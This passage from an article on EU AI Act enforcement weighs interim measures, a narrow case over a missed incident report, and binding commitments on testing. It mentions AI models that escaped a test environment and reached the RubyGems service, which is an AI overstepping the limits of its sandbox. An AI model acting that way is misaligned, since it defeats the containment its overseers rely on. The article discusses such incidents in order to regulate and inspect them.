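Under its new rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These are temporary orders that apply while it investigates. One example in the rules is an order keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a preliminary finding of a breach, which takes less proof than a final one.

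Even for a preliminary finding, the Commission must point to a duty that the company has broken, so interim measures wouldn't avoid the dispute about testing. A company could also object that Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures and that the Commission can't give itself a new power in a regulation meant to fill in procedural details. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model.

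The Commission would also struggle to argue in December that the matter was too urgent to wait for an ordinary case, because it waited until the autumn to ask formally about hacks that had become public in July. Interim measures would be more useful after the next escape.

Two older cases suggest what kind of order would last. In July 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, to let competitors use its system for dividing Germany into sales areas. An EU judge suspended the order within weeks, and the Commission withdrew it two years later. In April 2024 the Commission threatened to suspend a feature of TikTok Lite that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok paused the feature within two days and then promised to withdraw it permanently from the EU. The Commission made that promise binding in August, ending the case after 105 days.

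TikTok could give up one feature without losing much, whereas IMS Health would have had to share its most valuable asset with its rivals. An order to take a leading model off the market would be more like the IMS Health order, and the company would fight it as hard as it could. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares the more modest step of restricting internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. If the office applied the restriction only to tests of agents' hacking skills, the company could keep selling its models and an inspector could check the connection.

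### Starting with a narrow case

The AI Office already has a possible narrow case. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May. OpenAI's models had got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service programmers use to share code. To prove this breach, the office would mainly have to show what happened, when OpenAI knew about it, why it counted as a serious incident and that no report arrived. It wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI's whole approach to containment was inadequate.

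OpenAI could still argue that the Act doesn't cover tests, and that the Commission had no power to fine anyone in May. The Commission has a fairly good reply to the second argument if the report was still missing after 2 August, because the breach then continued into the period when the Commission could impose fines.

The narrow case would therefore bring the main legal question to court with much less staff time. If the Commission lost, it would know, before spending years on a larger case of the same kind, that it needed a change in the law. But the ruling could take years, and a loss would damage the larger case too. The Commission would also have to keep the missing report separate from the July attack, because EU law doesn't allow it to punish a company twice for the same conduct.

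Christoph thinks binding commitments could produce real changes without years of litigation if the office uses them early and openly. He warns that if the office accepts vague assurances, companies will conclude that it is afraid of confrontation. Neither side would first have to win the argument about testing, but other companies would still not know whether the Act covered their tests.

OpenAI's promise should cover all its tests because, as Pandit pointed out, a provider can say it has shut down the model involved and moved on to another. For example, OpenAI could promise that someone outside the test team will confirm that each environment is closed before agents run in it. It could also let the office pick a few test runs each month and read the complete logs. If the logs showed that OpenAI had broken its promise, the Commission could reopen the case with evidence it didn't have in 2026.
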